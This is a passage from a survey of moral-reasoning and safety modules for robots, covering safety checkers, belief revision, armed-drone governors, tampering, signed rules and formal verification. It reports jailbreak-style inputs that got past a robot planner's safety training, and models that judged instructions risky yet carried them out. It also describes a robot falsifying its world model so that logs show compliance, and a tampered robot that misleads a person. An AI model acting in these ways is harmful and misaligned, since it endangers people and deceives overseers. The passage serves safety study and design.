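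The 2026 benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, tests behaviour closer to that of a moral-belief module. According to Parada, it measures whether a planning model refuses unsafe calls to a VLA, whether it can predict that a task is impossible, and whether it asks a person for help when uncertain. Asking for help is the kind of referral that the safety trap described earlier calls for. Hansen and Xu report that the new planning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, beat its predecessor and other leading models on tests of following safety instructions and detecting people nearby. The model stopped a humanoid robot when a person came close and restarted it once the area was clear.

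This model is meant to be only one of a robot's protections. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a layered approach in which a model reasons about safety before acting, and separate low-level systems handle tasks such as collision avoidance. Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), also forbids customers to use the model for safety-critical work, including healthcare. That ban would probably cover a robot that fetches an elderly woman's prescription tablets.

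### Turning general rules into constraints

A constitution relies on a language model to both interpret and enforce rules, but other designs use the model only to interpret the rules and have an ordinary program enforce them. An early example, *Plug in the Safety Chip* (2023), took safety constraints stated in ordinary language and monitored them in linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "eventually". People still had to state the constraints for each place, whereas RoboGuard, presented in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025), generates them from general rules while the robot is working.

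1. Before the robot starts work, a designer writes a few general rules and a description of the robot, including every command it accepts. The rules in the experiments were to respect privacy, not to harm anyone physically, and to avoid areas that may be hazardous.
2. While the robot is working, a language model receives the current world model. This is a graph that lists places and objects, the routes between places, and the place from which the robot can reach each object.
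3. The language model goes through the rules one at a time, reasoning in writing, and produces a constraint φ⁽ⁱ⁾ for each rule *i*.
4. The software joins the constraints into one formula, φ_safe = φ⁽¹⁾ ∧ φ⁽²⁾ ∧ … ∧ φ⁽ⁿ⁾, so a plan has to satisfy all of them.
5. A conventional program converts the formula into an automaton, a set of states with rules for moving between them, and runs the robot's plan through it step by step. If the plan ends in an acceptable state, the robot carries it out. If not, the program substitutes behaviour that satisfies the formula.

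Suppose the world model shows the sister in the bathroom. From the rule about privacy, the language model could write

□ ¬ goto(bathroom),

where □ means "always" and ¬ means "not". A plan to go to the hall and then the bathroom breaks this constraint at its second step. When the sister leaves and the world model changes, the language model can write a new set of constraints without the ban. Nobody has to write a rule about this particular bathroom, and a person can still read the constraint that stopped the robot.

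The language model that writes the constraints never receives the user's instructions, so a visitor's instructions can't make it drop a rule. In a home, this is also a drawback, because if the sister calls out that the robot may come in, her permission has to reach the world model by some other route before it can lift the ban.

The researchers tested RoboGuard mainly with inputs designed to get past the safety training of the robot's planner, which was also a language model. The most effective inputs produced unsafe plans in 92.3% of simulated trials without RoboGuard and 2.3% with it. When the testers could also see RoboGuard's internal state and adapt to it, the rate was 5.2%. In trials on a real wheeled robot, RoboGuard stopped all 35 harmful requests. It didn't block any of the ten safe tasks in either setting. These were errands such as finding objects and inspecting harmless areas,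 and ten is too few to estimate how often RoboGuard would refuse a permissible errand in a crowded flat.

In one set of trials, the rate of unsafe plans rose from 4.3% to 12.8% when the language model had to produce its constraints without first writing out its reasoning about the rules.

RoboGuard comes with a proof that the final plan always satisfies φ_safe, so its remaining failures occur when the language model leaves a constraint out of the formula or writes the wrong one. In some trials, the language model had to identify a hammer as a possible weapon as well as a tool. The formula also depends on the world model. In one demonstration, the world model contained no people at first, so RoboGuard generated no constraint to protect anyone and let the robot explore. It added the constraint once the robot had detected a person. That timing is reasonable for a robot told to run into somebody,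 because it has to find them first, but it would be too late for the sister, whom the robot detects by opening the door.

The rules used in the experiments are also mainly prohibitions. Temporal logic can express an obligation, such as "eventually call for help", but a designer would need to include a general rule that leads the language model to write one.

### Constraints on movement

RoboGuard checks a plan made of named commands, which a VLA alone doesn't provide. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) describes CORE, the next system from RoboGuard's research group, which works on the robot's motion instead. CORE needs a general guideline such as "follow pedestrian social norms", but no map or list of rules for the particular place.

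In CORE, a vision-language model describes the safe and unsafe regions in a camera image using four spatial terms: on, near, around and between. For a wet floor, it might write "safe: on the floor" and "unsafe: around the wet-floor sign". Another program finds the floor and the sign in the image, and a depth camera places them on a grid of 20-centimetre squares that represents the surroundings. CORE counts the safe and unsafe observations for each square and treats the square as safe if at least half of them are safe.

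The last stage adjusts the motor command. Let *h* be the distance in metres from the robot to the edge of the safe region. CORE picks the command closest to the controller's proposal that doesn't make *h* shrink faster than 0.25*h* per second. The robot may approach the edge at up to 0.5 metres per second when it is two metres away and 0.25 metres per second when it is one metre away, and it must stop approaching when it reaches the edge. The method doesn't require the command to have a name.

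The researchers ran 60 simulated trials set in a warehouse, a hospital and a residential area. In half of them, the controller directed the robot somewhere it shouldn't go, such as through a line of traffic cones. The other half were harmless, so the filter had no reason to intervene.

| Filter | Correct outcomes |
|---|---|
| Receives the right constraints in advance | 98.3% |
| CORE, which infers constraints from the camera image | 95.0% |
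| Uses rules that a language model wrote before seeing the place | 55.0% |
| Only avoids obstacles | 50.0% |

The third row is evidence against relying on general rules alone. A language model that hadn't seen the scene produced sensible rules about hazard signs, but they prevented only one in six of the unsafe trips. On a real four-legged robot, CORE got 86.6% of 30 trials right. Most of the failures came from putting a constraint in the wrong place or failing to detect an object.

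Speed is another difficulty. The most accurate of the five vision-language models compared took 4.1 seconds per image, in which time a robot moving at half a metre per second covers about two metres. In some of the simulated failures, the model identified the danger only after the robot had entered the unsafe area.

CORE also has a mathematical guarantee that accounts for missed detections. With the researchers' settings, at least 90% of trips are guaranteed to stay within the safe region if their estimate of the detection rate is correct. A home-care robot that made 20 trips a day could leave the safe region on two of them every day and still meet the guarantee.

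The four spatial terms limit which moral beliefs CORE can enforce. CORE can keep the robot out of the area around an occupied bath, but it cannot stop the robot from reading the sister's letter aloud, because that doesn't involve entering a forbidden area.

### When the model knows better than it acts

All these designs use a language model's judgement in a separate component. A simpler design would let the model that controls the robot apply its own moral knowledge. *Look Before You Jump In* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is the best test of this so far. It introduces 91 simulated household scenes in which carrying out the instruction leads to harm. In 27 of them, the harm is clear from the instruction alone, as when the robot is told to put a knife on a baby. In one of the others, the robot is told to close the microwave, but a cat is in the path of the door. No scene has a safe way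 to complete the task, so the robot should refuse.

Chang's group tested twelve vision-language models in two ways. They showed each model the scene and the instruction and asked whether carrying it out would be risky. Separately, they had the same model control a robot arm in the scene through commands such as "pick", "place" and "refuse". Each model acted on three rewordings of every instruction. The table shows six of the twelve models. In the remaining trials, the robot failed at the task for other reasons.

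| Model | Called the instruction risky | Refused when in control | Caused harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 72.2% | 26.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.9% | 72.2% | 23.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.0% | 56.8% | 39.2% |
| Grok 4.7 | 92.7% | 24.9% | 46.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 77.7% | 10.6% | 54.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 95.6% | 12.8% | 63.4% |

GPT-6 Luna labelled more instructions as risky than any other model in the table and also caused the most harm. Across all twelve models, harm was most common when only the picture revealed the danger. Poisoning was the worst category. When asked, for example, to put a closed medicine bottle next to food or within reach of a baby, the models refused in only 6.7% of trials and caused harm in 61.1%. This is worrying for a robot that carries tablets around a flat.

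The researchers sorted the harmful trials by the short comments the models wrote as they acted. In 48.7% of these trials, the comments never mentioned the victim or the hazard. In another 16.3%, the comments identified a danger but the model still went ahead, often while guarding against the wrong danger. Claude Fable 5.2, for instance, put medicine beside a baby with a comment about "staying clear of the baby". The comments are weak evidence of why the models acted as they did, because the models wrote them after choosing their actions.

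Having the models write out their reasoning first made almost no difference. A reminder that the people and animals in the pictures were living beings reduced harm from 37.4% to 30.4%.

VLAs can't refuse in words, so Chang's group counted it as a refusal if the arm stayed still. Seven of the eight VLAs never refused. They caused less harm than most of the vision-language models, but only because they usually failed at the task. When the researchers trained one of them, π0.5, on harmless demonstrations with similar objects, it became more capable but didn't learn when to refuse, and its harm rate rose from 19.0% to 34.6%.

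Part of the gap between the vision-language models' answers and their actions may arise because asking whether an instruction is risky directs the model's attention to risk, while simply telling it to close the microwave doesn't. Chang's group also asked the question only about hazardous scenes, where a model that called everything risky would score 100%. The first column in the table therefore doesn't establish that these models can distinguish risky instructions from safe ones.

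Still, the results support a separate module. Suppose ordinary software asked GPT-6 Luna the risk question before every instruction and refused whenever the answer was yes. Only 4.4% of the hazardous instructions would get through, so the harm rate would be at most 4.4% instead of 63.4%. For Claude Fable 5.2, it would be at most 6.6% instead of 26.0%. The improvement comes from asking the question every time and preventing the acting model from ignoring the answer. GRACE's Guard could enforce such a verdict. The number of harmless errands the robot would refuse is unknown, and the software would need to repeat the question during the task, since a real cat may arrive after the robot has started.

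### Adding a second checker

No single checker catches everything, so designers often use several. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares its safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, where each slice has holes but a stack blocks most hazards. Adding safeguards helps only if they don't all miss the same hazards.

Suppose one checker reads the robot's plan, another looks at the camera image, and each misses 10% of violations. The robot commits a violation only if both checkers miss it, so

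P(both miss) = P(plan checker misses) × P(image checker misses, given that the plan checker missed).

If a plan checker and an image checker each miss 10% of violations and their errors are independent, both will miss 1% of violations (0.1 × 0.1), or 10 out of 1,000. But if the image checker misses half of the violations that the plan checker misses, 5% get through (0.1 × 0.5), or 50 out of 1,000. Testing each checker separately would not reveal this difference, because the image checker's overall miss rate is 10% in both cases.

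The second checker also adds false vetoes. If each checker wrongly blocks 5% of permitted actions, independently of the other, the robot refuses 9.75% of them (1 − 0.95²), nearly twice as many as with one checker. If the checkers also miss violations independently, adding the second cuts missed violations to a tenth. If they share half their misses, the second checker could catch only half of the violations the first one misses, while the household still faces the same number of needless refusals.

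Different language models are likely to miss the same hazards. Two models trained on similar text may both overlook the danger of a closed medicine bottle, and two models given the same picture will both miss someone behind a shower curtain. Asking one model repeatedly has the same weakness. CORE's guarantee allows for this, because a hazard that is hard to detect in one camera image will probably be hard to detect in the next.

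A second checker therefore helps most if it uses different evidence. For the bathroom, a sensor on the door lock would work well alongside a model that uses the camera image, because a shower curtain doesn't affect the lock. The sensor would miss people who leave the door unlocked, but there is no obvious reason the camera would tend to miss the same people.

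## Changing the moral beliefs and controlling who may change them

A second checker doesn't help if both checkers apply a belief that is out of date. Suppose the resident comes home from hospital with a tendency to faint. The robot still stays out of an occupied bathroom unless it detects danger, and it doesn't count silence as danger, even though silence may now mean that she has fainted.

Sandewall gave a more serious example, of a group that has always held homosexuality to be evil. The group may realise how much distress this belief causes, re-examine its reasons and drop it. A robot that received the group's beliefs on its first day and could not change them would keep applying the old one.

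### How Sandewall's robot would revise its beliefs

Sandewall wanted the robot to watch what people and other robots do and assess the results against its own value statements. If the sister switches on the bedroom light at midnight to check on the resident, who then lies awake for hours, the robot could adopt a belief against switching on that light. It could also discuss the event with the people who saw it, and learn that the resident was awake anyway because her hip hurt. Finally, it could review its own past acts, which Sandewall treated as part of having a conscience. A robot that judges that it acted wrongly might apologise, and might also change its beliefs or even its decision-making software.

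He left the method open, and each of these sources can mislead. The sister may be free to walk into the bathroom to hand the resident a towel, but this doesn't mean the robot is. A visitor may talk the robot out of a sound belief. The robot's own record is also lopsided, because it includes every towel delivered late but none of the intrusions that a prohibition prevented. The robot will therefore tend to weaken the beliefs that work best. The Andersons' program learned from cases that ethicists had judged, but this robot would judge its cases by the beliefs it was revising.

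### A consistency condition

Sandewall required that holding a belief not lead to results that are bad according to the same set of beliefs. This goes further than logical consistency. Suppose the robot believes that missed doses are bad and that it must tell the sister about every one. These beliefs are consistent, but the resident hates being reported on, so she starts hiding tablets and misses more doses than before. The belief about reporting now fails the condition, which logic alone could not have shown. Sandewall therefore wanted the software to repeat the check as new facts arrive.

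Read strictly, the condition would remove nearly every belief, since even the bathroom belief delays some towels. A graded version could compare totals. Let *M* be the set of beliefs, *b* one belief in it, and *H*(*X*) the total harm, scored by *M*, if the robot acts on the set *X*. Then *b* stays if

*H*(*M*) ≤ *H*(*M* without *b*).

However, the scoring includes *b*, so a belief that puts an enormous penalty on its own violation will always pass. Leaving *b* out causes the opposite mistake. If only the bathroom belief counts intrusions as harm, the score without it will include only the harm from late towels, and the bathroom belief will fail. Software can use the test to find beliefs that need attention, but a person has to decide what to do about them.

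The universalisability test described earlier covers problems that one household would never notice. Sandewall preferred to test the whole set of moral beliefs because testing every action would take too much deliberation. He also applied the test to the rules by which the robot suggests actions. For example, the rule "if the resident doesn't answer within a minute, call an ambulance" might save a life in one flat. If every care robot in the country followed it, ambulances would be tied up visiting people who were fine but hadn't heard the robot, perhaps because they were drying their hair.

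### Software for revising beliefs

Sandewall compared the software he had in mind to a reason-maintenance system, a classical AI program that stores each conclusion with the statements that support it. For example, "wait thirty seconds after knocking" may rest on "the resident walks slowly", which rests on "her hip is broken". When the hip heals and someone deletes the statement about it, the program traces what depended on that statement and withdraws the thirty-second wait, unless something else supports it.

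He thought keeping the beliefs free of contradictions would be very difficult, and preferred software that can reason despite them. In ordinary logic, a contradiction implies every statement, so a module that contained both "go into her bedroom at midnight" and "never go into her bedroom at night" could derive permission to read the sister's letters. One standard remedy is to find the largest subsets of the beliefs that contain no contradiction, and to accept only what follows from every one of these subsets. This example has two, one with the midnight visit and one with the ban on it, and both include the belief that the robot must not read the letters. The robot therefore leaves the letters alone and asks somebody whether to go into the bedroom at midnight.

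### Changing the facts to settle a conflict

Sandewall also suggested that a moral conflict may expose a mistake in the robot's world model. For example, a robot might detect a scream every evening at seven from the living room, where the resident has told it not to disturb her. Its duty to help conflicts with her instruction until it corrects its world model to show that the scream comes from the television. People sometimes rethink the facts in this way, and Sandewall asked designers at least not to rule it out for robots.

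The robot could use the same mechanism to remove almost any conflict. For example, it may have to deliver tablets by eight when they are in the bathroom and its detector indicates that someone is inside. If it revises its world model to mark the bathroom as empty, the conflict disappears, and anyone who reads the log afterwards will conclude that the robot obeyed all its moral beliefs.

A conflict should therefore be able to prompt the robot to look again, but the robot should never treat it as evidence about what is there. Looking again can do harm if the robot does it only when the first answer is inconvenient. The detector described earlier misses 5% of occupied bathrooms. Assuming independent errors, a robot that looks up to three times and goes in at the first "empty" will walk in on 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, of the people inside. If it always takes three readings and follows the majority,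 it will walk in on about 0.7%.

### Changes that people state aloud

People can also revise a robot's moral beliefs by talking to it. Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026), in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, built this into SocialBot, a dialogue program that has to respect people's changing wishes about their private information. SocialBot stores each statement with a time stamp and works out what the person now permits.

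| Earlier statement | Later statement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Do not share my medical records" | "You may tell my husband what prescriptions I'm taking" | Her husband may hear about prescriptions; the rest stays private |
| "You must share my health conditions with my children" | "Do not share my medical records" | Nobody may hear anything, including the children |
| "You may share my medical records" | "Do not tell my husband what prescriptions I am taking" | The program may share the records, but not tell her husband about prescriptions |

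If Karli permits part of what she has already banned, the permission is thus an exception to the ban. If she later bans something broader than what she permitted, the ban cancels the permission. A ban on part of what she permits is an exception to the permission, whichever came first. If she hasn't mentioned a subject, the program uses a default, which designers can set to "forbidden" for sensitive matters such as medical data and "permitted" for ordinary acts such as walking. The rules ensure that the program never infers that she both permits and forbids an action.

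The rules give a precise answer to a common problem, but the second row shows that they can produce a result the speaker didn't intend. Karli may have been thinking of strangers when she made the later statement, so a home-care robot should ask whether she meant her children too. "You must share" also only lifts a ban, because Olson and colleagues use norms to restrict plans, not to start them. The rules settle conflicts only among one person's statements, so they don't help when the resident and her sister disagree.

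### The ethical adaptor

Arkin and his colleague Patrick Ulam took a much more cautious approach to learning from harm. Their ethical adaptor restricts what the robot may do without changing its moral beliefs. In *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, Arkin, Ulam and Wagner describe it as a companion to the ethical governor, for attacks that the governor permits but that turn out worse than predicted. The adaptor stores a number they call guilt, though they don't claim that the robot feels guilty.

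After each attack, the software compares the damage with the governor's estimate. If the damage exceeds the estimate by more than a set margin, the guilt value *G* rises. Criticism from an operator can also raise it. The update is

*G* ← *G* + *a*(*β* − *θ*), where *β* = Σ *σ*ₖ*β*ₖ + *τ*.

The four quantities *β*ₖ measure friendly casualties, civilian casualties, and the amounts by which civilian casualties and damage to civilian buildings exceeded what the target's importance allowed. Each has a weight *σ*ₖ. The operator can add an amount *τ*, and *θ* is a threshold specific to the robot. The factor *a* lies between 0 and 1 and is smaller for more important missions.

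Each class of weapon has its own limit, with the lowest limits for the most destructive classes. When *G* passes a class's limit, the adaptor switches off that class for the rest of the mission. When *G* reaches its maximum, the adaptor switches off all weapons, and the aircraft can only do work such as reconnaissance. *G* never falls during a mission unless an operator overrides the adaptor.

In the simulated demonstration, an unmanned helicopter carried guided bombs, missiles and a chain gun. The maximum was 100 and *a* was 0.75. The helicopter bombed an enemy unit, expecting no civilian harm, but killed two civilians and badly damaged a building. The increase was

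0.75 × [(0 × ∞) + (2 × 1) + (1 × 50) + (1 × 25)] = 57.75,

which switched off the bombs. It used missiles on the next target, more civilians died than predicted, and *G* reached 100. All the weapons went off until an operator overrode the adaptor or a review took place after the mission.

The infinite weight is meant to make any friendly casualty produce the maximum. A programmer has to handle it carefully, because 0 × ∞ gives "not a number" in standard computer arithmetic. Testing whether that value exceeds a limit returns false, so every weapon would stay on.

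Arkin and colleagues say they chose the weights arbitrarily. With those weights, the adaptor responds more to bad predictions than to harm. The two deaths themselves contributed 1.5 of the 57.75 points, and the rest came from exceeding what the target's importance allowed. If the governor had predicted the same deaths and damage, the comparison would not have raised *G* at all.

Removing permissions suits an armed drone, which can nearly always do less. A home-care robot that has spilled tea might reasonably lose permission to carry hot drinks. But if it bruises the resident and loses permission to lift her, it needs a substitute, such as calling a carer, just as it does after a veto. The adaptor also doesn't improve the rules. The design includes a post-mission review that could add prohibitions, but the group had not built that review.

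### Who may change what

Arkin's governor keeps the laws of war in long-term memory and the rules for a single mission in short-term memory. Changing the long-term constraints requires two-key permission, so no one can do it alone.

*Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) proposes that overriding a prohibition in the field should require two authorised people, ideally the operator and an immediate superior. Each must send a separate code, and neither code may come from the robot. The software then reports the override to legal authorities. One person can immediately stop the robot from firing, without giving reasons. The paper adds that it may be wise to leave out the option to override a prohibition, so that the robot can only err towards holding its fire.

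The published logic for overrides has a flaw. It combines the governor's verdict with the operator's override by "exclusive or", which means that an override always reverses the verdict. Suppose an operator uses it to stop an attack that the governor permits. A bus then drives up, and the governor withdraws its permission. If the override is still on, it now reverses a refusal, and the drone may fire. Separate commands would avoid this:

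may fire = (governor permits OR two keys permit) AND NOT stopped.

Arkin and colleagues also rule out learned changes during a mission. Between missions, the software must explain any learned change to the operator. Before each mission, the operator reviews every obligation and any prohibitions added since their training, then types their name to accept responsibility. The people who write a rule and those who translate it into code are each responsible for their part. In the only trial, an experimenter played an untrained user, so the trial tested whether the right warnings appeared on screen but not whether a busy operator would read them.

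In a home, one person should be able to stop the robot immediately, but not to make lasting, restrictive changes to beliefs that protect everyone. For instance, deleting the exception for danger from the bathroom belief would restrain the robot but put someone's safety at risk.

Some beliefs still have to be easy to change. In Poulsen, Byford and colleagues (2019), *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*, Adam Poulsen argues that a care robot should adapt to each patient's values, but only within limits that people set in advance. In GRACE, the human adviser always has the final say over the rules, and Jahn and colleagues allow that adviser to be one user or a committee. A flat with two residents probably needs finer divisions:

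| What someone wants to change | Who may change it |
|---|---|
| A permanent belief, such as "help anyone in danger" | The manufacturer and the care provider together |
| A belief that protects one person, such as "don't read the sister's letters" | That person |
| A detail within set limits, such as how long to wait after knocking | The resident |
| What the robot is doing at this moment | Anyone present can stop it |

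### From helpful to aggressive

All these permissions work only if nobody bypasses them. Vanderelst and Winfield (2018), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, tested how much an intruder would have to alter. They used two NAO robots, one playing a human and the other its assistant, in an arena with two marked positions that served as buttons. One button earned a reward and the other a penalty. Only the assistant had information about which was which.

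About once a second, the assistant predicted the result of five options: doing nothing, going to either button, or pointing at either button. It scored each result for the human and for itself with

*q* = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(*d* − 0.25))),

where *d* is the final distance in metres from the wrong button. Ending up on the wrong button scores about 0.08, and ending up a metre away scores almost 1. One line of code then turned the two scores into a single value for each option, and the three versions of the robot differed only in that line.

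| Version | Value of an option | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | *q* for the human | Pointed out the right button when the human was heading for the wrong one |
| Competitive | *q* for the robot | Went to the right button itself, sometimes blocking the human |
| Aggressive | −*q* for the human | Pointed to the wrong button when the human was heading for the right one |

The paper plots three runs of each situation. The experiment shows that the helpful and aggressive robots can share all their machinery for predicting what people will do, with only a minus sign separating them. It doesn't show that real people are so easily misled, because the "human" was programmed to always follow the assistant's pointing.

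Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that the risk of tampering raises "serious doubts" about putting ethical decision-making into safety-critical robots such as driverless cars. They accept that intruders can also take over a car without moral rules, but think a car with explicit moral rules is much easier to turn into a weapon, because the rules concentrate control of its behaviour in a few places. Two years earlier, in a preprint of *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) still advocated ethical robots and asked for laws to prevent their misuse.

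How far the later conclusion applies depends on what the module can do. Their module could propose and impose actions, which is how the altered robot came to point at the wrong button. After tampering, a module that can only veto would let bad proposals through or block good ones, but it could not generate a plan to cheat someone. The planner that lets Bremner's robot rescue people would also let an intruder generate harmful plans. Leaving out the module also protects less than it did in 2018, because many host controllers now contain language models that can predict how people will react.

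### Locks, signatures and logs

Vanderelst and Winfield consider the risks from dishonest manufacturers, from users or technicians who choose bad settings, and from hackers. Ethical standards and the fear of exposure may restrain manufacturers. Vanderelst and Winfield recommend hard-coding the ethics to prevent bad settings, so that neither users nor support engineers can change them. But this would also stop a resident who has started to faint from changing them, so a home-care robot needs access controls that let authorised people make changes.

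The paper suggests protecting the rules from hackers by encrypting them or having the robot authenticate them with a secure server, though it predicts that determined hackers will steal the keys. In the 2016 version, the robot shuts down if authentication fails, which is dangerous if it is lifting someone out of the bath. In the 2018 version, it keeps running without its moral rules, so an intruder could remove them by making authentication fail. It would be safer for the robot to keep working with the last approved copy of the rules.

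Digital signatures make it possible to control who may change a robot's moral beliefs. A signature is a number computed from a file with a secret key. The robot stores a matching public key, which can check signatures but not create them, so the robot can detect a change to a single character without contacting a server. The signature has to cover both the beliefs and the code that applies them. In the button experiment, a signed list of rules would have passed every check, because the change was in the line of code that computed the score.

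*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) proposes a standard markup language for a robot's ethical rules, so that certifiers and accident investigators can read them. Vanderelst and Winfield worry that users could edit rules in such a format. Signing also settles this disagreement, because if the robot runs only signed files, few people can change the rules even though everyone can read them.

Logs help when prevention fails. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presents a draft open standard for a robot flight recorder, which securely stores sensor data, movements and control decisions. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* proposes that it also record the internal states of the ethical governor, so that an investigator could find out why the robot made a wrong decision and recommend a change to its ethics. For this, the log needs to record which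 version of the beliefs was in force at the time, who approved it and why. A copy should be kept outside the robot, where an intruder who controls the robot can't erase it.

### One change from start to finish

The resident's fainting can serve as an example. She wants the robot to come into the bathroom if she doesn't answer its knock.

1. **Proposal.** She or her carer writes down the new belief, the reason for it and the belief it replaces: "If someone in the bathroom doesn't answer within thirty seconds, treat this as danger." A robot that learns from experience could submit proposals in the same form, but not approve them.
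2. **Conflict check.** The software compares the new belief with the others and lists the cases where the robot's behaviour would change. One is the sister, who showers with the radio on and never hears a knock. The household limits the belief to times when the resident is inside, which means the robot must be able to tell the two women apart.
3. **Renewed verification.** An engineer reruns the proofs and the stored test cases on the whole set, since a proof about the old beliefs may not hold for the new ones.
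4. **Trial.** For two weeks, the robot goes on obeying the old belief and records what it would have done under the new one. Suppose it would have gone in six times, and each time she was drying her hair. The household adds a louder call and another thirty seconds, and repeats the trial. A carer looks in on her in the meantime.
5. **Approval.** The change affects a permanent belief about danger, so the manufacturer and the care provider both sign it, with the resident's consent. The robot installs it between tasks. In *Architecture for Simulating Behavior Mode Changes in Norm-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2025), a simulated agent makes a new plan from the moment its settings change, and the software judges its earlier actions by the settings in force at the time. Both rules make sense here, provided that nobody switches settings while the robot is holding her.
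6. **Undoing it.** The robot keeps the previous signed version, and the resident can restore it with one command. It should refuse anything older, because an outdated version still has a valid signature and an intruder could reinstall one with a known fault. The new belief also needs a review date, when the robot asks the resident whether she still faints. Otherwise it may go on walking in on her for years after she has recovered.

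## Proving that the module applies its beliefs correctly

The robot now treats a minute of silence from the bathroom as a sign that the resident has fainted, and an engineer has rerun the proofs with this belief included. The household may conclude that the robot is "verified", a word that can cover three different claims:

- The module follows its beliefs. If the world model records the resident in the bathroom and a minute of silence, the module lets the robot in.
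- The robot's actions have the effects it predicts. The resident really is in there, and the opening door won't hit her as she lies on the floor.
- The beliefs are morally right. Her safety justifies the intrusion, and a minute is the right time to wait.

A proof can establish that the module follows its beliefs, because the program and the beliefs are both written out exactly. Proving anything about the effects of the robot's actions requires assumptions about the flat that may be false. A proof cannot show that the beliefs are morally right, only that they give the answer people have already agreed on in a particular case.

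### Searching every possible run

Most proofs about moral-belief modules use model checking. The checker starts from a state, which is a snapshot of the program's memory and its surroundings. Wherever several things could happen next, it follows one, then goes back and tries the others. It stops following a branch when it reaches a state it has already examined. If a run breaks the stated property, the checker prints that run as a counterexample. If the search ends without finding one, the property holds in every run, including those that no tester would have thought of.

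The search can finish only if the number of states is finite, but a real arena has infinitely many positions, so Dennis and colleagues ran their checks on the 25-square version of the e-puck hole experiment described earlier. The hole is in the centre, and the robot and both humans start in a column along one side. At each step, the robot can move to any square, and each human has a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. They also rewrote the consequence engine in Java because their checker, Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), executes Java programs along every possible path.

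They proved that the robot always reaches its target. They could not prove that no human ever falls into the hole, because the hole can block the robot's path to a human who needs help. They then had the robot also perceive whether a human is in danger and whether a safe path leads to that human. With this addition, they proved for each human that if the robot detects the danger and has a safe path, the human never falls in.

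The theorem is true, but it depends partly on an accident of the layout. The robot can reach only one human at a time, so if both step towards the hole together, it should have to abandon one. The property held because the robot's first move was always to the same far corner. From there, the hole blocked the path to the second human whenever both were in danger, so the guarantee didn't apply to that human. If the robot had chosen at random among equally good squares, the result would have been different.

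The group also exported the model to PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities. The first human never falls, and the second falls with a probability of 0.71875. This is exactly 23/32, the kind of fraction expected when the only chance events are coin tosses. The physical e-puck robots had given very different results.

| Result | Grid, calculated | E-pucks, 33 runs |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human saved | 100% | 58% |
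| Both humans saved | 28% | 9% |

The calculation is exact for the grid, but the grid leaves out most of what made the physical task difficult. The robot on the grid can reach any square in one step, so it is not hindered by the dithering that made the e-puck fail so many rescues. The physical "humans" also drove steadily towards the hole instead of deciding at random at each step. The 71.9% figure therefore applies only to the grid and should not be quoted as the risk of standing near an ethical robot.

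### Checking the engine on its own

Dennis and colleagues then removed the grid and checked the engine alone. They wrote a test environment that offers the engine four actions with no meaning attached. For each action, the environment reports any combination of four outcomes: the human falls in the hole, the robot falls in the hole, the human collides with something, and the robot collides with something.

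Each of the four actions has four possible outcomes, which makes 16 yes-or-no facts and 2¹⁶ = 65,536 combinations for the checker to cover. The group proved that the engine selects an action predicted to drop the human in the hole only if every other action is predicted to do so too. They also proved that it selects an action that drops the robot in the hole only if every alternative would drop the robot or the human in the hole or involve the human in a collision.

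This result is more useful than the one from the grid because it doesn't depend on where anyone is standing. It applies whenever the simulator reports those four outcomes, even if the reports are inaccurate.

The number of combinations to check grows very quickly. Adding a fifth outcome, such as "the robot sees someone undressed", makes 20 facts and 1,048,576 combinations, 16 times as many as with four outcomes. Ten actions with ten outcomes each would make more than 10³⁰ combinations, and checking a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years.

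The proof also depends on how the environment describes harm. Each action involves either a human collision or none, so the proof is sound but doesn't cover an action that hits three people. If a simulator counted those collisions separately, the engine could choose one fall over three collisions, as shown earlier, and the property would be false.

### Checking rules written in Python

The program checked in the grid study was a new version of the engine, written for the checker. Bremner and colleagues wanted to verify the decision module they had written in Python and run on their NAO robots. Extracting an accurate model from Python code is difficult when the code is mixed in with the rest of a robot's software, so they kept the moral rules separate and wrote a program to translate them for AJPF.

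The translator accepts only a restricted kind of Python. A rule's condition can combine beliefs with AND, OR and NOT, and its body is a list of steps with no loops or branches. The function that compares two tasks is a chain of "if" statements. The checker then supplies every possible input, covering whether the human is close to danger and which task is better on each test. Ties are possible on the first three tests but not on the final one, which concerns walking distance or waiting time.

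The group checked three properties, which correspond to Asimov's laws:

1. If the module chooses a task, no alternative would keep the human significantly safer.
2. If it chooses a task that leaves the robot farther from where a human ordered it to go, the alternative would put the human in more danger.
3. If it chooses a task that puts the robot in more danger, the alternative would put the human in more danger or leave the robot farther from where it was ordered to go.

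All three held, but the time needed rose steeply with the number of tasks.

| Tasks to compare | States searched | Time per property |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 1,192 | 43 to 52 seconds |
| Three, with any results | Unfinished | Stopped after a week |
| Three, with consistent results only | 1,708,076 | 64 to 76 hours |

Two tasks form one pair, so the first three tests can come out in 3³ = 27 ways. Three tasks form three pairs, which gives 3⁹ = 19,683 ways, and five tasks form ten pairs, which gives about 200 trillion.

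Bremner and colleagues considered three tasks sufficient for model checking because the planner adds three when it proposes a rescue. But it adds them to the two tasks the host controller has already suggested, and in the rescue trials the module compared all five. The model checking therefore didn't cover the choice the robot made in those trials. The properties very probably still hold for five tasks, since the module only ever compares tasks in pairs, but showing this takes a further argument.

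### Why the comparisons must not form a cycle

A module that never chose anything would satisfy all three properties, because each one begins "if it chooses". Bremner and colleagues therefore also checked that the module always eventually chooses a task. With three tasks, the checker found a counterexample in which the first task beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first. No task is then the best, so the rule for picking the best task doesn't apply and the robot is left without one.

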